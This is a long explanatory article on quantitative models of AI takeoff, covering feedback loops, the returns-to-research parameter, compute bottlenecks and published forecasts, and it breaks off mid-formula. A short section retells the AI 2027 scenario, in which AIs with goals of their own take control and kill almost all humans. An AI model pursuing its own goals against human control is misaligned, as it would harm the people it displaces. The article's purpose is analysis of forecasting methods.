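# What quantitative models of AI takeoff can and cannot establish

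## What do these models try to predict, and what are they made of?

In AI forecasting, "takeoff" means the period in which AI capabilities rise from partly automating AI research to far beyond human level. A quantitative takeoff model describes that period with equations in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The forecaster supplies starting values, such as how much computing power a leading company owns and how fast its algorithms improve. A computer then runs the equations forward in time, and the forecaster notes when the simulated AI passes certain milestones.

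Tom Davidson published an early quantitative model of AI takeoff, the Full Takeoff Model, in 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, built another called GATE. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The group built the model anyway because forecasters have to weigh all the relevant considerations somehow, and equations let other people inspect and change how they are weighed.

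### Stocks, flows and a loop

A dynamical model is a set of rules for how a system changes from one moment to the next. A model of an AI company, for example, might track its computing power, its researchers, and its know-how about training AI (better algorithms, better data). Modellers call these quantities stocks. Flows are whatever increases or reduces the stocks over time. Chip deliveries add computing power, hiring adds researchers, and discoveries add know-how.

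Without feedback from its AI, the company would improve at a rate set by its budget and staff. The feedback loop arises because the company's AI speeds up its research. The company's know-how and computing power determine how capable its AI is, and capable AI writes the code for experiments and helps decide which ones to run. The company then makes discoveries faster, which adds to its know-how and makes the next AI more capable. A simulation repeats this cycle, starting each pass from the values the last one produced.

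Two things slow the loop. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and research staff, however fast they work, still need chips to test their ideas. The computing power a company uses for these tests is its experiment compute, while training compute is used to build the AI itself. When experiment compute is scarce, the choice of experiments matters a lot. Some models therefore track coding ability separately from research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

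### Takeoff is not takeover

Readers sometimes confuse AI takeoff with AI takeover, which would mean AI systems gaining control against human wishes. Takeoff models do not represent takeover, because they contain no variable for an AI's goals or for whether people can still switch it off.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains both a takeoff and a takeover, several years apart. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, retold the plot in an August 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 50). AI automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence within about a year, which is the takeoff. Robots that build robots follow in 2028. By 2030, AIs with goals of their own effectively run everything, which is the takeover, and in this ending they kill almost all humans. In a second ending, the leading company slows down a little, changes its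 methods and ends up with AI that shares human aims. Capabilities rise steeply in both endings, so readers cannot use a model of how fast they rise to judge which ending to expect.

### Dates and speeds

Forecasters use these models to predict when a milestone will arrive, which they call a timelines forecast, and how long it will take to get from one milestone to the next, which is a forecast of takeoff speed. A person can easily become more cautious about timelines and less cautious about takeoff speed.

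Forecasters call their final view, after adjusting a model's output by judgement, an all-things-considered forecast. Lifland made one in December 2025. With his parameter values, the AI Futures Project model gave late 2030 as the median date for the full automation of coding, and a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years. He moved the date later, to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. But he raised the 43% to 60%, because the model's equations leave out AI that helps to design and manufacture hardware.

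It is also unclear how the milestone's arrival date relates to the speed of takeoff. In the model's runs, early arrival tends to come with fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, was not sure that this is right. He reasoned that if the milestone comes late, companies will have accumulated enormous computing power by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecast dates have also been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Its earlier forecasts were vague on this point, and the forecasters had made different assumptions from one another.

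### Measuring capability

To run the loop, a modeller needs a number for how capable an AI is. Modellers usually use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, and it rises as algorithms and data improve.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later, improved methods would let it reach the same capability with 25 units, so software efficiency has risen fourfold. The company has also bought more chips and trains its next model with 300 units. That model's effective compute is 300 × 4 = 1,200 units, twelve times the first model's, though the company used only three times as much actual compute.

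Measuring how much compute a new method saves requires a yardstick for when two AIs have "the same capability". The AI Futures Project itself calls the idea that a single compute figure determines capability "increasingly fraught". Two yardsticks come up throughout the literature.

The first is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses to track progress. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds at a given rate. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Kokotajlo interprets this to mean that you are better off hiring a human for coding jobs much longer than the horizon and using the AI for much shorter ones. He noted in the AI Futures Project post that, under this interpretation, doubling the horizon at a constant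 pace would never produce an AI that beats people at tasks of every length. This is one reason some modellers prefer superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The second yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The AI Futures Model treats the index as a logarithmic scale of effective compute, so every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. A steady gain in points per year therefore means that effective compute is multiplying by the same factor each year, and "acceleration" means gaining more points per year than before. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set the current level at 161 and the growth rate at 15 points a year.

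### The milestones

Older forecasts often tried to predict when "artificial general intelligence" would arrive, but people meant different things by the term. The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the first as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The table gives the four most important milestones, with the tests that the group set in December 2025.

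| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than AI coding help | AIs alone, on 5% of the company's compute, code as productively as its human coders would with no AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI research no longer needs human researchers | Meets the AC test, and on 1% of the compute has the research taste of a staff in which everyone matches the best researcher |
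| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Stands as far above the best human as twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

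The first two milestones concern the work of an AI company, which the equations describe, while the last two concern cognitive work in general. The AI Futures Project says its translation from one to the other is very rough, so a date for TED-AI or ASI involves more guesswork than a date for AC.

### Three kinds of speed-up

A claim that AI makes AI research "four times faster" can refer to any of three quantities. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' coding. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of the research staff, whose work also includes reading, planning, discussion and meetings. Progress acceleration is the rate at which AI capabilities improve divided by a stated historical rate. Coding uplift is normally the largest of the three, because AI helps more with coding than with other parts of the job.

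Bottlenecks make research speed up less than labour productivity does. Suppose a project takes ten days, with people working for four days and waiting six for experiments to run on the company's chips. If every employee became four times as productive, the work would take one day, but the waiting would still take six. The project would take seven days instead of ten, which makes research about 1.4 times as fast.

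Real companies would adapt, for instance by planning more carefully and running fewer wasteful experiments, so the ten-day project probably exaggerates the problem. Ryan Greenblatt used a more forgiving formula in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He was responding to a staff survey in which employees of the AI company Anthropic had put their productivity gain from a new model, Mythos Preview, at about four times. His formula is:

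speed-up of research = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

If labour increases fourfold and experiment compute stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt estimates that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. The extra labour speeds up only the algorithmic share, so overall progress is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75, times as fast as before.

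The exponents are guesses, as Greenblatt says. He finds it somewhat plausible that labour's exponent should be 0.7 or only 0.3, which would make progress 2.1 or 1.3 times as fast for the same fourfold gain. He also did not believe the gain was fourfold. He estimated Anthropic's gain at the time at about 1.75 times for research engineering and 1.55 times for all labour, and under his formula the second figure makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Someone could therefore quote 4, 1.75, 1.55 or 1.2 as the speed-up for the same company in the same month.

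Part of the problem is that survey answers depend on which question is asked. People asked how long last week's work would have taken without AI tend to give a high number, because that work included low-value jobs that nobody would have done without it. Greenblatt prefers to ask how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally well off. Asking how many extra employees would make up for the loss of AI gives yet another figure, because doubling the number of employees is worth much less than doubling everyone's speed.

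METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found much the same gap when METR examined the company from the inside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model put themselves at around 12 times their unaided productivity. The company's benchmark index, however, was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the staff figures as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain does not translate directly into the same gain for the company. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.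 The 1.9 figure is also not the ratio of progress with AI to progress without it, because staff already had some help from AI during METR's baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025.

### From one run to a forecast

A single run of a model gives a single date. If a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the milestone arrives in three years. But the forecaster is unsure of both numbers. If the milestone needs 100,000 times today's level and growth is fivefold a year, the wait is about seven years. If it needs 100 times and growth is twentyfold, the wait is a year and a half.

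Monte Carlo simulation handles uncertainty about many parameters at once. The forecaster gives a range for each parameter and says which values in it are more likely. The computer draws a value for each parameter at random, runs the model, records when the milestone arrives, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the milestone arrives by 2030 is the model's probability that it will arrive by then. Modellers can also hold one parameter at chosen values while drawing the others at random, to see which parameters matter most. METR did this in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It found that a faster rise in the difficulty of software research and a slower conversion of capability into automated tasks delayed automation most.

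The method accounts only for the uncertainties that the forecaster has included. Every run uses the same equations, so if the equations are wrong, all the runs are wrong. Modellers call uncertainty about the equations "structural uncertainty".

People then summarise thousands of dates in different ways, and the summaries can be years apart. Suppose nine runs put a milestone in 2027, 2028, 2028, 2028, 2030, 2032, 2037, 2050 and never. The mode, the most common year, is 2028. The median, with as many runs before it as after, is 2030. AI forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates like this, because a milestone can't arrive earlier than today but many things can slow it down. Lifland's all-things-considered forecast from December 2025 gave automated coding a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 90% chance only by 2085. A modeller can also set every parameter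 to its median and run the model once, but the resulting date need not equal the median of all the runs.

A scenario, by contrast, describes one path in detail, and the detail makes it improbable as a whole even when its outline is a reasonable guess. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told AXRP that the team gave the particular goals they had written for their fictional AIs perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of being right.

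The year in that scenario's title caused much confusion. When drafting began in early 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but 2027 was still at or near the year they thought most likely, and changing the scenario's dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on co-writer Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

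After the new model came out in December 2025, several newspapers reported that a leading forecaster had pushed back his prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists errors in the coverage. Some articles implied that the forecasters had been confident of 2027. *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, among others, compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the result of a single run of the new model at median parameters. They also attributed that run to Kokotajlo, although the parameters were Lifland's. Comparing medians shows real delays of two to four years, with Kokotajlo's date for general AI moving from 2028 to the end of 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. But by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

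## Under what conditions does AI that improves AI keep speeding up?

Once AI does the research that improves AI, progress keeps speeding up only if the AI workforce grows faster than discoveries get harder to make.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy model to illustrate when progress keeps speeding up. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding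 up. Progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

Nearly all takeoff models contain a more general version of this race, in an equation that modellers borrowed from economics.

### The growth law for ideas

Many theories of economic growth once implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a growth law that fits the record better. For AI software, the law reads:

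S′/S = c · S^(−β) · R^λ

S is software efficiency and S′ is its increase per month, so S′/S is its growth rate. R is research input, the amount of research being done at the time. The constant c only sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling them multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research input produces.

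Now suppose research input grows at a steady rate, as it roughly does when a field keeps hiring. Software grows steadily too, but only if the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in S^(−β). That happens when β times the growth rate of S equals λ times the growth rate of R, which gives:

growth rate of S = r × growth rate of R, where r = λ/β

r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. If r is 0.8, a field that doubles its research input every year gets 0.8 doublings of software efficiency a year. Eth and Davidson define r using cumulative research, meaning all the work ever done, but under steady growth cumulative research and yearly research input double at the same pace. Economists call r the "returns to research", a term that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces to a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

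### A one-off boost fades

Suppose that λ and β are both 1, and that research input and software efficiency both double every year. The company then gives its staff an AI assistant that doubles everyone's output. The assistant never improves, so from then on research input is twice what it would have been without the assistant.

At first, software efficiency grows at twice its old rate, but the company also uses up the easy ideas faster, so growth slows. Solving the equation shows that growth is 33% above the old rate after one year, 14% above after two and 7% above after three. Efficiency ends up twice as high as it would have been without the assistant. Since efficiency was already doubling every year, the company gains a permanent lead of one year but no lasting increase in its growth rate.

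Doubling research input once multiplies the growth rate of software by 2^λ at first and its eventual level by 2^r. The long-run growth rate then returns to r times the growth rate of research input. Jones drew the same conclusion for whole economies, where long-run growth depends on factors such as population growth. Lasting acceleration therefore requires the growth rate of research input to keep rising.

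### Closing the loop

AI could supply that. Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, so R is proportional to S. Substituting S for R in the growth law, and absorbing the constant of proportionality into c, gives:

S′/S = c · S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β (r above 1), the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller than β (r below 1), the growth rate falls. When r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. Forecasters call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, because software research alone drives it.

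Even if AI does all of the research, progress can still slow down if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* against the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Their condition for acceleration is that a 1% rise in software efficiency must increase the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, through all routes combined. With R proportional to S, this is the same as r > 1. Ord (2026) derives the same condition from Jones's law in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but the threshold is also 1.

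The argument depends heavily on the step "R is proportional to S". This step is straightforward if better software just means more copies of the same AI. But software progress also makes AIs smarter, and it's unclear how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth. Eth and Davidson therefore count any improvement as a doubling of software if it raises the AIs' research output as much as running twice as many copies would. This makes the proportionality true by definition, but software progress defined this way is very hard to measure. The proportionality also fails if research depends on something that software can't supply, such as human judgement or more chips for experiments.

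### A worked example

If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Assuming the first doubling takes four months, the table shows what happens over ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 2.3 months | 1.1 months | 23 months |
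| 1.0 | Equally long | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 7.0 months | 13.9 months | 81 months |

The first few doublings are similar in all three cases. The second doubling takes about three and a half months when r is 1.2 and about four and a half when r is 0.8. An observer with noisy measurements would have trouble telling these two paths apart, even though the path with r at 1.2 reaches the thousandfold gain almost five years earlier.

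Setting β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it makes λ equal to r, and economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is set to 1 and β is adjusted to keep r the same, ten doublings take about 25 months at r = 1.2 and 98 months at r = 0.8. If λ is 0.5, they take 31 and 61 months. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and both r and λ affect how sharply. For a given r, a lower λ, which means that researchers get in each other's way more, brings every path closer to plain exponential growth.

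The starting speed also matters. Eth and Davidson consider a case where AI has just taken over the research and the first doubling takes one month. With r at 0.7 and no diminishing returns from doing more research in parallel, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, which they think is roughly comparable to today's yearly progress from software and hardware together. With r at 3, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Progress can therefore still be dramatic when AI takes over AI research and r is below 1, but it is fastest at the start.

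### Why infinity is not a prediction

At r = 1.2, the doubling times in the table shrink from 4 months to 3.5, then 3.0, and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings take only about 31 months in total, so the equation, taken literally, implies that software becomes infinitely efficient in month 31. Any r above 1 produces this kind of finite-time singularity.

In their 1960 paper *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted an equation of this kind to two thousand years of human population growth and calculated that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The equation described the past well, but the growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since.

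Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the literal infinity. Modellers use the equation because it may fit part of the path better than an exponential does, possibly across a very large range of capability, even if only for a short time. He compares the singularity to those in physics, where an infinite value means that the model must break down somewhere before that point.

One likely reason for the equation to break down is the time it takes to go around the loop once, which Ord calls the generation time. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as though every tiny discovery instantly made the researchers better, but a company has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before seeing any benefit. In the example above, the thirtieth doubling would take about two days, which is very little time to train a new model.

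A company could still get several doublings out of a single generation, but Ord proves that this isn't enough for a singularity. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each one adds a finite amount, so the total is always finite. A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. This happens in a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, they achieve the next doubling in one year and the one after in six months, and the speed reaches infinity at the end of year four. Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to fall like that, because designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades and improving a training method takes months.

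He expects instead that growth would rise from its human pace to a much faster machine pace and then stay roughly exponential, because the generation time would have stopped falling. Growth can therefore accelerate without heading towards a singularity. If an AI's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity.

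It also means that a measured r above 1 is weaker evidence of an explosion than it looks, because whether the curve blows up depends on how the relationship behaves over its whole range, and a measurement covers only a small part of that range. Ord still counts such a measurement as some evidence of an explosion. He would also want to know how r has been changing, and how far and how fast the generation time can fall.

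Some infinities, by contrast, are possible but not very important. If an AI stops making mistakes on a particular set of tasks, its average time between mistakes on them goes to infinity. METR's time horizon is a somewhat similar measure, so it could in principle become infinite while the AI still lacked abilities that the tasks don't test.

### Ceilings

Software can't improve forever on a fixed set of chips. Eth and Davidson note that only finitely many algorithms could run on them, so one must be the best. Progress could stall long before reaching that limit because the basic approach can't be improved much further. A perfected neural network may still be far less capable than the best possible program for the same hardware, and the AI may lack training data about things nobody has written down.

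If software progress has a ceiling, an accelerating curve eventually levels off into an S-shape. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model this by subtracting a fixed amount from r each time software doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. They guess that the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can fully automate AI research.

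This way of modeling the ceiling has a large effect when r starts only a little above 1. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is a millionfold improvement away, which is about 20 doublings. Then r falls by 0.06 per doubling and drops below 1 after the fourth, so progress starts to slow with 16 doublings still to come. If r started at 3, it would stay above 1 for the first 13 doublings. Davidson and Houlden say their rule could be too aggressive or too conservative. If r instead stayed at 1.2 until just below the ceiling, the same starting values would produce a far more dramatic explosion.

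One part of the work can also have a lower ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, small programs that run calculations on a chip. If these already use half of the chip's theoretical capacity, perfecting them can only double their efficiency. Or suppose that training an AI involves two steps that each use half the compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if it eliminated all the compute used in that step, training would still need half as much compute as before. They call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the other step too. They expect spurts where checking a result takes few resources, as in making existing models run faster. This is another reason not to extrapolate from a short period of rising growth.

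### Growing compute

The analysis so far assumes a fixed number of chips. This simplifies the mathematics, but Davidson and Houlden call it "obviously a conservative assumption", because companies will presumably keep buying chips.

If compute grows too, research input is proportional to compute times software efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Steady growth still requires software to grow at r times the rate of research input. Solving for the growth rate of software gives, for r below 1:

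growth rate of software = r/(1 − r) × growth rate of compute

Software settles at the same growth rate as compute when r = 0.5, and at four times that rate when r = 0.8. In the worked example, software at r = 0.8 took 81 months to double ten times. If compute doubled every 16 months, software would keep doubling every four months and complete ten doublings in 40 months. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of chips doubles about every seven months. If compute for AI research kept up that pace and r stayed at 0.8, the software doubling time would fall from four months towards 1.75, so software progress would accelerate for a time even though r is below 1.

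When r is below 1, progress depends on the supply of chips. If compute stops growing, for example because power or money runs short, each software doubling again takes longer than the last. In the runaway case, where r is above 1, software progress keeps accelerating without new chips until r falls.

But AI may also affect the supply of chips. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these economic loops and the software loop add together, and that progress accelerates when the total exceeds 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.8 would not be enough on its own, but it would be if the economic loops added 0.3. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly, since building factories and power stations takes longer than changing code.

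## How strong is the feedback loop, on the evidence?

Researchers estimate r, the returns to research, from past trends by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If a field's algorithms become twice as efficient every nine months and its research input doubles every year, r is 12/9, or about 1.3.

Economists have studied the same relationship in other industries. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2020 work of Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research to keep improving at a steady rate. In the growth law, this means that β is above zero, but r can still be above 1 if ideas get harder to find slowly enough. Chip makers have needed more and more researchers, yet by an earlier estimate of Davidson's, the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling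 of cumulative research spending. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, the figure was about five. Eth and Davidson think both numbers may be somewhat too high, but r was still far above 1.

### Estimates for software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed ways of fitting Jones's law to data, with examples ranging from the productivity of whole economies to software. All three worked at Epoch AI. Eth and Davidson later collected Epoch's estimates for several kinds of software.

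| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers, which solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition because they consider the other four less relevant to frontier AI. From 2012 to 2022, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this trend with the growth in the number of researchers in the field. Headcount is a rough measure of research input, since the average researcher may have become better or worse over the decade. The trend also measures how efficiently AI is trained, while the feedback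 loop depends more directly on how efficiently the finished AI runs, because that affects how many AI systems a company can put to work on research with its chips.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimate by judgement. Better training algorithms combine with other improvements, such as fine-tuning and methods that make a finished model run faster, and together these might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that the efficiency figures miss might double it again, giving a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast and the question is what happens when it stays fixed. Each of these adjustments could be larger than the gap between the measured 1.4 and the threshold of 1. The final range therefore depends more on their judgement than on the measurement, and it includes both accelerating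 and slowing progress.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are similarly cautious in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They find the evidence that r is above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models probably leave out something important.

Forecasts also depend on uncertain quantities other than r. Davidson and Houlden had to estimate how far software could improve before reaching its ceiling. They interviewed various people about possible gains beyond the efficiency of the human brain, then asked reviewers to check the results. In a discussion of the work on the forum LessWrong, Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty about the ceiling is much wider than the range in their Monte Carlo simulation. A wider range would give more probability to very dramatic explosions.

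### When compute runs short

The adjustment for fixed hardware is difficult because researchers and computing power grew together in the past. Suppose the two contribute equally to research, both double every year, and software efficiency doubles 1.4 times a year. An analyst who counts only the researchers will estimate r at 1.4. If computing power then stops growing, a doubling of researchers produces only 0.7 doublings of software efficiency, which is too few for progress to accelerate.

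This example assumes a particular relationship between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general formula, which economists call a constant-elasticity production function:

R = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research input, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is very large, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute. If σ is zero, every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, and extra researchers without it achieve nothing. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), the form that Greenblatt used for Anthropic.

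The next table shows what happens when AI multiplies research labour by a hundred while compute stays fixed, with labour and compute weighted equally.

| σ | Research input after a hundredfold rise in labour | Research input with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times as high | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.89 | 7.3 times | 325 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

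If σ is above 1, the condition for runaway progress on fixed hardware is still r > 1. If σ is 1, r must be greater than 1 divided by labour's weight, a threshold of 2 in this example. If σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, since it would mean that human researchers alone could set off an explosion.

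But a ceiling can be so high that it hardly matters for a forecast. At σ = 0.89, the ceiling is 325 times the starting level, and a company could make very fast progress for years before getting near it. At σ = 0.5, most of the possible gain comes from the first few doublings of labour.

People can be a bottleneck too, as long as AI can't do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting limit on research capacity, which depends on the share of tasks AI can do and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks raises research capacity to four times what humans could manage alone. The limit rises to 100 times if AI can do 90% of the tasks, and to 10,000 times if it can do 99%. The human bottleneck therefore disappears as automation nears completion, whereas a shortage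 of chips remains even when AI does all of the work.

### Four companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, so σ can be inferred from the strength of that response. Their 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, give an estimate of 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34. At that value in the table, a hundredfold rise in labour makes research input 35 times as high.

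They then assumed that researchers learn mainly from experiments nearly as large as the company's best models. Under this assumption, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow, so the number of experiments a company can run depends on its research compute divided by its training compute. They now estimate σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

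The same history can support both answers because a unit of compute became cheaper relative to a researcher, while near-frontier experiments grew so large that each one became more expensive. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If the relevant price is that of a unit of compute, they were replacing labour with compute as it became cheaper, but if it is the price of an experiment, they were spending more despite rising prices, apparently because they couldn't do without the compute.

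Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, the most important quantity, so better statistics on the same data wouldn't settle the matter. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A different ratio could affect σ only if it had varied over the decade, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

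The other data are also rough. The headcounts include operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, the first estimate falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so a value below 1 is quite possible. When they calculate compute prices another way, it falls to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold their own theory treats as decisive.

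The disagreement is largely about whether useful experiments have to be large. Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the compute that experiments need, and that researchers can often learn from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop runs early, or work on methods that need little compute, such as better prompting.

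Whitfill and Wu's second model addresses part of this. In that model, more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also raise the frontier that experiments have to match. A fixed ability to extrapolate from small runs doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller experiments were enough.

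There is also evidence that many past algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless until a company has enough training compute to exploit them, so capabilities stagnate once compute stops growing. But researchers may have found such algorithms because compute was growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work in small training runs.

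A company could help by running an experiment that gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measures how much progress each makes. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. Asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. One commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post doubted that such experiments were the right approach and wanted researchers to study the obstacles to automating real research, such as AI's inability to learn on the job.

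### What one more point of capability is worth

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a rough estimate of the whole loop's strength. They multiply three numbers:

loop strength = r × rise in research input per ECI point × ECI points gained from better software

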